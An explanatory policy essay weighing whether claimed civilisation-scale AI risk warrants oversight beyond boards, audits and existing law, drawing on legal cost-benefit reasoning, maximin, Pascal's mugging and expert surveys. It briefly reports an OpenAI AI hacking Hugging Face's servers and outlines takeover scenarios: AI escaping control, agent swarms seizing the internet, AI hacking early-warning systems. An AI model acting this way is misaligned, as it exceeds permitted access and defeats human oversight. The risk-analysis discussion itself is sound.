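# Does a claimed civilisation-scale risk from AI call for oversight stronger than corporate governance, audits and existing law?

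## Civilisation-scale risk, ordinary controls and stronger oversight

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. At the end of 2026, the main checks on them in the United States are the same as for any large business: a board of directors, auditors, the threat of lawsuits, and statutes written without AI in mind.

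Leaders of these companies have warned, unusually for executives, that their own product could endanger humanity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2026 that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly, according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, spoke of "civilization destruction" in 2023, as the Associated Press recalled in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Also in 2023, hundreds of scientists and industry figures, including the heads of top American laboratories, signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be taken as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war.

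Little binding law has followed, at least at the federal level. Several American states have passed AI laws, but VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Amodei first called for a slower pace. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but it is voluntary and, as Business Standard pointed out in *US AI accord*, not a law.

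Many people conclude from this mismatch that the worse the possible harm, the stronger the oversight must be, so AI needs more than the usual controls on companies. This is the argument from severity. Its opponents include President Donald Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, and David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council. Sacks dismissed Amodei's latest proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and startups cannot.

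### What makes a risk civilisation-scale

A civilisation-scale risk is a possibility of harm that would kill a large share of humanity or permanently disable its institutions. The definition does not specify how likely the harm is. Extinction would count, and so would a catastrophe that left a billion people alive but without working governments, power grids or trade, and with no prospect of rebuilding them.

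Most disasters that regulators deal with, however terrible, have a limited toll. When a chemical plant explodes, hospitals in the next city treat the injured, courts hear the claims and engineers at other plants change their valves. When a bank fails, a central bank can lend and a rival can take over the deposits. The toll of large cyberattacks has so far been limited too. In 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic said the hackers were very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attack was serious, but organisations that weren't targeted could help those that were, or learn from what happened.

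Civilisation-scale harms differ from ordinary ones in more than the number of deaths. Thousands of plant explosions spread over a century might kill more people than some wars do, but society would keep adapting throughout. A civilisation-scale harm could remove the people and institutions needed to adapt.

The definition leaves some cases to judgement. A pandemic that killed one person in a hundred would cause some 80 million deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War, and people could disagree about whether that is "a large share of humanity". Job losses and discriminatory software fall outside the definition unless they somehow cause institutions to collapse permanently. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* reports that some critics consider these problems more pressing and regard talk of extinction as a distraction from them.

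### The routes that people claim for AI

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can correct them or switch them off. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described to the Security Council events moving too fast for people to follow or intervene. He and his co-founder Greg Brockman went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November 2026. In their view, even a perfectly aligned system, one that has the goals its makers intended, might escape human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding.

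An engineered pathogen is a germ that somebody builds or alters, for instance to spread more easily or kill more often. The fear is that an AI model could give criminals expertise they lack, and that they would release a disease that kills most of the world's population. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has also described a version in which an out-of-control AI itself uses robots to make and spread the pathogen.

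Attacks on infrastructure would disable systems that everything else depends on, such as electricity, payments and communications. In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not give safeguards more time, The New Indian Express reported. Even a long outage would normally be a limited disaster. It would reach civilisation scale if it spread and lasted until supplies of food and medicine collapsed, or if it led to something worse. Russell gives the example of an AI that hacks into early-warning systems and so persuades people to start a nuclear war.

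Russell stresses that the existential fears are not about current systems, and he thinks the risk from human misuse is higher over the next year or two. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, considers the situation "still controllable".

Misuse and loss of control can begin at different stages, which matters for oversight. A criminal needs access to a model, so checks before its public release could catch much of the danger of misuse. But a developer could lose control of an unreleased model while training it or using it for internal research. Amodei (2026) therefore treats the two dangers separately in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and testing, while loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can inspect the model's internal workings, and whether it is willing, or required,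 to hold the model back.

### The ordinary tools

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can dismiss the managers. The managers run the internal controls, which are procedures that settle, for example, who may approve a model's release and what tests must come first. Directors generally owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders, not to strangers the product might hurt. Anthropic departs from this in part because it is a public benefit corporation, an American legal form in which directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It has also been a listed company since November 2026, as The Business Times noted in *‘Beyond our control’*, so its shareholders now include stock-market investors.

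An audit is a check by someone who did not do the work. In a financial audit, an accountant from an outside firm samples a company's records, tests its procedures and gives an opinion on whether its published accounts are fair. In an external audit of AI safety, an outside body examines a company's controls, to see whether staff follow the rules, or its models, to see what they can do. The two checks can reach different results, because a developer might follow its own rules and still build a dangerous model if the rules were poor. In both cases the auditor only reports its findings, and someone else has to act on them.

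Under liability law, a person who has been injured can sue. In an ordinary negligence case, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. A court can then order the company to pay, though often its insurer pays instead, having charged a premium that reflects the risk. No official approves anything in advance, but a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

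AI companies are also bound by general laws that apply to everyone, such as the statutes against breaking into computers, deceiving consumers or misleading investors. Public authorities enforce many of these laws, and courts can sometimes order a company to stop unlawful conduct. But the laws were written for older kinds of wrongdoing, and a prosecutor has no obvious statute for challenging the training of a model on the grounds that it was too dangerous.

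### The ladder of stronger measures

Strong oversight means public powers beyond these tools. The main ones, in rough order of how far they reach into a company's freedom, are:

1. Compulsory disclosure: a developer must publish or file certain facts, such as its risk assessments and its serious incidents.
2. Compulsory audits: a developer must let an outside body examine its controls or models, whether it wants to or not.
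3. Approval before release: an authority must agree to each model before the developer puts it into use.
4. Licences: a developer needs permission to do the work at all, and the authority can attach conditions or withdraw it.
5. Stop orders: an authority or court can halt the training, release or use of a model.
6. Bans: a legislature forbids a kind of system, however careful the builder.
7. International control: states bind one another to limits and agree on how to check compliance.

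Restaurants in many countries are already subject to some of this. They need a permit to open, and an inspector can close them if the kitchen is filthy. CNA's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* quotes Max Tegmark's complaint in December 2025 that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants". Tegmark is the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long raised concerns about AI.

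Proposals tend to combine several levels of oversight. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises Amodei's outline for legislation, which includes mandatory risk assessments, independent safety testing with a government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-level access. It also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, whereas some members of Congress want to permanently outlaw superintelligence, AI that exceeds human intelligence. In September 2025, more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on "red lines" with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* notes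 that they did not specify what the red lines should be.

### Strictness, timing and who decides

The controls on the ladder can vary separately in how strict they are, whether they act before or after harm, and who has the power to apply them. The ladder is therefore not a single scale from weak to strong, although people often argue as if it were. For example, an international treaty could require only the exchange of incident reports, which would be milder than a national licence.

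A control's strictness is how much it forbids or costs. An early control can be mild, such as a duty to file a form before each release, and a late one can be severe, such as a damages award that bankrupts the company. "Stronger oversight" may therefore mean heavier penalties under a familiar kind of control or a new power to intervene early, and someone may well favour one and oppose the other.

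Whether a control acts before or after harm matters most when the possible harm is civilisation-scale. Before harm, an official might look at a model's test results and decide whether to approve it, refuse it or wait. The official has to judge a danger that may never materialise, so will inevitably be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others, and careful companies bear the cost along with careless ones. After harm, a court or agency can find out what went wrong and who suffered, and companies that hurt nobody have no damages to pay. For bounded harms, acting afterwards is often cheaper and better informed. But it requires victims who can sue, a working court and a company that still exists, and a civilisation-scale harm could remove all of these. Any control on such a harm therefore has to change what companies do beforehand, through a direct rule or through fear of a later penalty,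 and that fear makes sense only if somebody would be left to impose the penalty.

Whether a control comes before or after the harm also depends on which harm is meant. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. A stop order issued in response would have come after that break-in but before any larger one. Small accidents can prompt controls in time to prevent large ones if the small ones come first and someone notices them.

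In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A government stop order could have produced the same delay, but because Anthropic imposed this one itself, it can lift it whenever it likes. Earlier in 2026, the company had removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would otherwise dominate the industry. Amodei now wants binding rules for everyone: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

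Law can give the power to a regulator, a court, a legislature or an international body, among others. In an earlier post, *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI argued that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Altman warned the Security Council against letting one person, company or country use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. That concern complicates any choice, because a government that could decide who builds such models would itself hold a great deal of power over them.

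Compulsory audits fall between ordinary controls and strong oversight. The law already requires listed companies to submit their accounts to outside auditors, and hardly anyone thinks that drastic. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports required audits for all frontier developers, could fairly present them as an existing tool applied to a new subject. But two people who both favour "mandatory audits" may be asking for quite different things, depending on what follows a bad report. An audit stays close to ordinary company governance if the findings go to the board and the board decides what to do, but it becomes the first step of approval before release if an authority can block the model because of them.

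## The argument that severity sets the strength of oversight

The argument from severity has four premises:

1. The risk is credible: AI really could cause civilisation-scale harm.
2. The worse the possible harm, the stronger the oversight it warrants.
3. The ordinary tools fall short of the strength that this harm warrants.
4. Stronger oversight would lower the risk at a bearable cost.

Anyone who accepts all four should conclude that AI needs more than boards, audits, lawsuits and general law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a legal version of the argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They hold that because AI might cause extinction, states already have a duty under international law to regulate it, even though scientists disagree about how likely extinction is.

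But someone could believe in the danger and still reject stronger oversight. They might think that courts and insurers can handle the risk, or suspect, like Sacks, that new rules would mostly protect large companies from small ones. So the case for stronger oversight depends a good deal on premises that have little to do with how severe the harm would be.

People who argue that worse harms warrant stronger oversight can appeal to expected harm, irreversibility or an aversion to catastrophe. Each of these grounds supports a somewhat different kind of oversight.

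### Expected harm

In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, broke loose from a pier in Manhattan and drifted into a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard the barge to notice the leak, because the bargee who looked after it had left 21 hours earlier.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He made the owner's duty depend on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who neglects a precaution is liable if B is less than the expected harm, which is P multiplied by L.

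Hand thought it fair to expect a bargee aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. But he also considered the burden of this precaution, and didn't expect the bargee to live aboard without a break, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

In the formula, L is the severity of the possible injury. If L doubles and the probability stays the same, a precaution twice as burdensome becomes worth taking. A civilisation-scale harm could therefore justify a heavy burden even at a low probability. Hand was judging one company's carelessness after the event. The argument from severity concerns what a state should demand beforehand, but it also compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it might avert.

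Richard Posner, an American judge and law professor, applied similar reasoning to risks that could end the world in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, which examined asteroid impacts, a hypothetical particle-accelerator accident, climate change and bioterrorism. He set aside superintelligent machines because he thought they would need decades of scientific progress. Parson (2007) explains Posner's "inverse cost-benefit analysis" in *The Big One*, a review of the book. The method divides what society spends each year on avoiding a catastrophe by what the catastrophe would cost. The result is the annual probability at which that spending would equal the expected harm. If the best estimate of the true probability is much higher, society should probably spend more.

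Posner put annual spending on the asteroid risk at about 4 million dollars and the cost of a two-kilometre asteroid strike, which might kill 1.5 billion people, at 3,000 trillion dollars. Those figures imply an annual probability of roughly 1 in 800 million, but the estimated probability was far higher, at about 1 in 250,000. Parson found the conclusion persuasive, although he pointed out that it leaves open what the extra money should buy.

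His deeper objection was that Posner compared total spending with total expected harm, when the useful comparison is between the next dollar of spending and the harm it prevents. Suppose society spends E on precautions, a catastrophe would cause harm L, and its probability, P, falls as E rises. Society bears the spending plus the remaining expected harm, or E + P × L. This sum is lowest when one more dollar of spending reduces the expected harm by exactly one dollar.

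The right amount to spend then depends on how much spending lowers the probability. If every 1 percent increase in spending lowers the probability by *a* percent, the best level of spending is E = *a* × P × L. Posner's shortcut is right only when *a* equals 1. If *a* is 0.1, society should spend a tenth of what the shortcut gives. If no available measure can lower the probability, *a* is zero and society should spend nothing, however large L is.

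Hand's opinion is ambiguous about whether he meant the total costs and benefits of precaution or those of the next unit. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, also argue that the test he used differs somewhat from the one modern economists attribute to him. This hardly matters for a barge, because everyone knows that a man on board can raise the alarm, but it matters more for AI, where people disagree about whether the available precautions work at all.

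### Irreversibility

Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so the people designing oversight have to rely on theory, tests and smaller accidents. Calculations of expected harm leave this out because they count a catastrophe as a very large amount of ordinary harm.

Small annual risks also add up. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, cites an official estimate that New Orleans had a 0.33 percent chance each year of a flood like the one in 2005. Over thirty years, that comes to almost 10 percent. New Orleans could build better defences after the flood, but a civilisation that ran the same odds of extinction could not improve its defences afterwards.

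In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In finance, an option is a right to trade at a set price in the future, and the buyer pays for it without knowing whether it will be useful. A government could similarly create an authority with the legal power and technical staff to halt a training run, years before it knew whether it would want to halt one.

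Irreversibility is therefore a stronger reason to prepare early than to restrict developers constantly. The authority in this example might go a decade without restricting any developer and still be worth its budget.

Irreversibility is also harder to define than it first appears. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards. If strict rules delayed an AI system that would have helped to find a cure, the deaths in the meantime would be irreversible too. Sunstein distinguishes two meanings that are more useful. A decision may destroy the flexibility to choose differently later, or it may destroy something unique. Human extinction would do both, on a scale that no delayed medicine could match, but an assessment of strict rules should still count the deaths that delay would cause.

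### Aversion to catastrophe

Parson puts the expected toll from asteroids at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all of it from the largest and rarest impacts, even though asteroids kill hardly anyone in a normal year. On expected harm alone, this is no worse than a disease that reliably kills the same number each year. Someone who would pay more to eliminate the asteroid risk than the disease is averse to catastrophe, and gives severity more weight than it gets when deaths are multiplied by their probability.

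Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, argues that people facing catastrophic risks of unknown probability should adopt an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". Regulators would identify the worst that could happen under each policy and choose the policy whose worst case is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin.

Sunstein applied the rule to AI in a later essay, *‘We simply do not know’*. He takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either earn you 100 dollars or get you shot, and option B will either earn you 50 dollars or get you a slap on the wrist. You might choose A if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, but B would look much wiser if you had no idea of the odds.

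B is attractive partly because, at worst, choosing it means missing out on 100 dollars and getting a slap on the wrist. Gardiner borrowed his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin makes sense when people can't assign probabilities, when one option has an outcome they could hardly accept, and when they care little about what they would give up by playing safe.

Writers disagree about how much a society would lose by playing safe on AI. Posner's general view was that people in rich countries gain little well-being from becoming richer still, so extra wealth rarely makes up for extra catastrophic risk. If so, a society could give up some of AI's benefits without much regret. Sunstein, by contrast, expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

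Economists have long objected that only infinitely cautious people would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes probabilities where, by definition, there are none. But he accepts that complete ignorance is rare. More often, regulators can place a risk within a range, such as 1 to 5 percent, and calculate the expected harm at both ends.

Maximin also works badly when several catastrophes are possible. A society that spent whatever it took to eliminate one of them could have nothing left for other serious dangers, even those with a 90 percent chance of happening. Sunstein therefore asks, more roughly, how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and how much society would lose by guarding against it. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable, for AI as for pandemics, when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to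 learn more would be imprudent, and he accepts that these measures may turn out to be excessive.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, is less hesitant. He calls AI a prime example of a technology suited to maximin, and thinks meaningful regulation is better than waiting for precise numbers. However, his belief that everyone might die led him to endorse a modest first law, SB 1047, which he called "a small step". The California bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

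### A worked example

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that each life is valued at 1 million dollars. The total loss would be 8,000 trillion dollars. The value per life is deliberately low, since researchers who study what people will pay to avoid small risks generally arrive at several million dollars in rich countries. Suppose also that strong oversight would cost 100 billion dollars more than the ordinary tools, including the cost of delayed or abandoned products.

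Strong oversight breaks even when the reduction in probability, multiplied by the loss, equals the extra cost:

100 billion ÷ 8,000 trillion = 1 in 80,000

Stronger oversight is therefore worth its cost if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 80,000 beyond what corporate governance, audits and existing law achieve. The cost and the reduction in probability must cover the same period, so if the 100 billion dollars is an annual cost, the reduction must also be annual.

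That is a very small reduction. If the ordinary tools left a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, strong oversight would only have to remove one eight-hundredth of it. Lower valuations don't change this much. Posner once priced extinction at 600 trillion dollars by valuing each life at 50,000 dollars, and at that price the required reduction in probability is still only 1 in 6,000.

The calculation shows how much strong oversight would have to achieve to be worth its cost, but not whether it would achieve that. The table below gives the result for three possible effects of oversight on the probability. The last column repeats the calculation with a loss ten times as large, which someone who also counted future generations might prefer.

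| Effect of strong oversight on the probability of catastrophe | Net result if the loss is $8,000 trillion | Net result if the loss is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 1 in 20,000 | Gain of $300 billion | Gain of $3.9 trillion |
| Leaves it unchanged | Cost of $100 billion | Cost of $100 billion |
| Raises it by 1 in 80,000 | Cost of $200 billion | Cost of $1.1 trillion |

The table does not include the original size of the risk. A 10 percent chance of extinction is no reason to pay for oversight if oversight cannot change it, but oversight that could halve a 1 in 10,000 chance is worth a great deal of money.

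If oversight has no effect, the 100 billion dollars is wasted however severe the catastrophe would be. If oversight raises the risk, for instance by pushing development towards less careful builders, a more severe catastrophe increases the expected harm from oversight, just as it increases the expected benefit when oversight works. So the more severe someone thinks the catastrophe would be, the more reason they have to worry about choosing a bad regulator.

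The same calculation can compare two tools. Suppose compulsory audits cost 10 billion dollars and cut the probability by 1 in 40,000, which is worth 200 billion, while a licensing system costs 100 billion and cuts it by 1 in 50,000, which is worth 160 billion. Audits are the better choice, and would remain so even if the loss were a thousand times greater. If licensing cut the probability by 1 in 20,000 instead, it would be worth 400 billion and would be the better choice despite costing more.

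As the possible loss grows, the burden a tool imposes matters less and the risk it removes matters more. Severity is therefore a reason to choose the more effective tool over the less burdensome one, but it isn't evidence of which tool is more effective. "Stronger" in the argument from severity means greater public power over companies, which might or might not remove more risk. The argument needs separate evidence that it would, and its fourth premise is only an assumption that such evidence exists.

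In work summarised by the American Economic Association, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that conventional cost-benefit analysis can fail for global catastrophes, because what a society would pay to avert one depends on the others it faces. The 1 in 80,000 figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how the quantities fit together, and would be a poor basis for a budget.

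### Pascal's mugging

If it is worth spending $100 billion to cut the probability of extinction by 1 in 80,000, then it is worth spending $1 million to cut it by 1 in 8 billion. No one can tell a reduction that small from zero, so anyone who described a frightening enough risk could demand the money, and then demand more by describing another risk.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who claims to have magical powers and offers the mathematician Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but he hands over the wallet because the reward is so large that even a minute chance of it outweighs the wallet's contents.

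Pascal can't protect himself simply by becoming more sceptical as the promises grow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented the problem, explained why in his post *Pascal's Mugging*. Some formal theories of evidence assign lower probabilities to claims whose shortest descriptions are longer. But a short description can specify an enormous number. In one notation, 3^^3 means about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 means a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. By adding one character, the mugger can therefore increase the stakes by a far larger factor than the longer description reduces the probability.

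*Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposes a blunt remedy, an "Anti-Mugging Axiom" under which probability multiplied by value can never exceed some limit. Past that limit, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. But the limit is hard to set, because a low one would treat extinction as no worse than some much smaller disasters, and a high one would still let some muggers succeed.

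The same post also points out that a mugger's claim raises the chance of other strange possibilities, such as that he is an evil tempter who will do something dreadful if Pascal agrees. There is no good reason to think the favourable possibility outweighs the rest. Similarly, if a one-in-8-billion chance that a rule prevents extinction counts in its favour, a comparable chance that it causes extinction has to count against it, and at such odds nobody knows which chance is larger.

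People also make mistakes in their calculations. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell continued Bostrom's story by having a friend advise Pascal to allow for errors in his estimates. Parson's account of the accelerator accident gives an idea of how large such errors can be. Before a new collider started up in 2000, scientists at its laboratory estimated an upper limit on the annual chance that it would destroy the Earth. The limit ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on their assumptions. If a policy is worthwhile at one end of that range and absurd at the other, the case for it depends on the choice of assumptions.

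The best protection is a threshold of plausibility. Gardiner would apply maximin only to realistic threats, and the first premise of the argument from severity likewise requires the risk to be credible. Some versions of the argument lack this requirement. Druzin and colleagues note general agreement that the risk from AI is "non-zero", but so is the risk that the mugger's threat is real. Their description of the chance as "non-trivial" gives the argument better support.

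Most people who worry about AI claim that the probability of catastrophe is more than vanishingly small. According to Tokson, most AI experts in one survey put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or higher. Such an estimate may be badly wrong, but if it is even roughly right, the comparison with Pascal's mugger fails.

### Risks on both sides

Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a serious possible harm before it is proven. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known formulations. The Rio version only rules out uncertainty as a reason for inaction, while the Wingspread version puts more emphasis on a duty to act.

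Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* that the precautionary principle is incoherent. Every option carries risks, including precautions, so the principle, applied consistently, forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government required to block anything that might cause serious harm would have to block a new AI model that might help someone build a weapon. It would also have to block its own ban on the model, since the ban might delay a medical discovery or leave the country without a defence against somebody else's AI.

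This objection is strong against a rule that treats possible harm as enough to justify a ban. It is much weaker against the Rio version, which removes one excuse for inaction but still lets governments weigh the dangers of acting. The argument from severity needs only the Rio version, provided that its defenders weigh those dangers when they reach the premise about bearable burdens.

The risks of taking a precaution and of going without it are not always similar in size. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American group that supports precautionary regulation, argues that offshore oil drilling risks catastrophic and irreversible harm, while saving energy in order to drill fewer wells carries no appreciable risk. The comparison is harder for AI, because people could die if a useful model is given up. Still, the harm from delaying a model's release by several months would normally be bounded,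 unlike the harm from extinction. A government that compares the worst cases therefore has a reason to accept the delay.

Sunstein's own alternative, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, relies on this kind of comparison. It applies only to the gravest risks, and he thinks maximin makes most sense when one policy's worst case is much worse than the other's and the safer policy doesn't sacrifice too much. The principle can justify a precaution without letting every conceivable harm rule out a policy.

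But maximin gives a clear answer only if strong oversight has the milder worst case. Some critics fear that a state that controlled the most powerful models could use them to establish a permanent tyranny, which might itself disable humanity's institutions for good. If that is a realistic possibility, both policies have a civilisation-scale worst case and maximin does not favour either. Regulators would then have to compare how likely catastrophe is under each policy, even though the reason for using maximin was the lack of reliable probabilities.

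## How much weight a claimed risk deserves

On 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, but gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). "Really, really badly" could mean extinction, but also a lasting dictatorship or an economic collapse, and he gave no timeframe.

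The first premise of the argument from severity is that the risk is credible. A regulator checking this premise would find many numbers like Amodei's, but hardly any two measure the same thing.

### What the warnings claim

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. Common Dreams quotes his post, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and his estimate of more than 10 percent within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Hubinger was talking about future systems and considers the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US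 Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

Some insiders give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent but gives no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure applies only without strong oversight, so it can't be averaged with estimates that allow for governments stepping in.

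Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board the same week, attached a different condition. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it "without more robust alignment", and that then "most people could die". Stuart Russell told the Associated Press that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence is "comparable to playing Russian roulette". He may not have meant the odds literally, but one bullet in six chambers is a 17 percent chance, within the 10 to 20 percent that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has given.

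An engineer who says that 10 percent of a type of valve will fail has usually counted valves, but there is no comparable record from which to calculate the risk AI poses to civilisation. Axios explains that people in AI laboratories can use "10 percent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears it as a measured failure rate.

Extinction is also harder to argue for than collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction, and concludes that anyone who predicts extinction has to describe an additional mechanism that would reach all the survivors. Civilisation-scale risk includes the permanent collapse of institutions, so showing that extinction is far-fetched does not by itself refute the first premise.

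### What surveys of experts find

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its newest results in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

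The survey asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. Across three wordings of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

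Nine in ten people did not reply to the survey, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes checks for this kind of bias in the 2023 round, and the survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. But the survey team accepts that the newest sample does not represent all AI experts. Frontier developers now publish less in the venues the survey draws from, so their staff are probably underrepresented, and the result could be lower than insiders' own estimates. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found in 25 interviews that academics were more sceptical than frontier laboratory staff about explosive growth in AI's abilities.

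The answers also depend heavily on wording. In the AI Impacts survey, the median date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the median date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098. One would expect these dates to be close together, and the survey team can't fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes an even larger gap of more than 69 years in earlier results. If researchers give such different dates for such similar events, their probabilities of extinction should also be read with wide margins of error.

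Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent to a version of the extinction question among people attending an event at Harvard. The mean among AI researchers in 2023 was 16.2 percent, and the difference is probably due in part to worried people choosing to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the question. Models learn from published text, which includes these surveys, so their agreement with the researchers probably comes from that text.

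The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its expert panel a more precise question in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

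| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Although these figures are opinions about something that has never happened, they are more useful to a regulator than a bare p(doom) because they specify an event, a date and a condition. They also suggest that people who disagree about the danger may really disagree about how fast AI will improve.

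Headlines about AI "catastrophe" often refer to events much smaller than a civilisation-scale disaster. In an MIT study from June 2026, 272 experts considered 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and one very bad hurricane can cost $100 billion.

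The surveys show that the worry extends well beyond a few outspoken employees, but a regulator can't tell from them whether the risk is closer to 1 percent or 20 percent.

### The sceptics

In their book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call estimates of the probability of a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate them. They conclude that policymakers should not act on such speculation.

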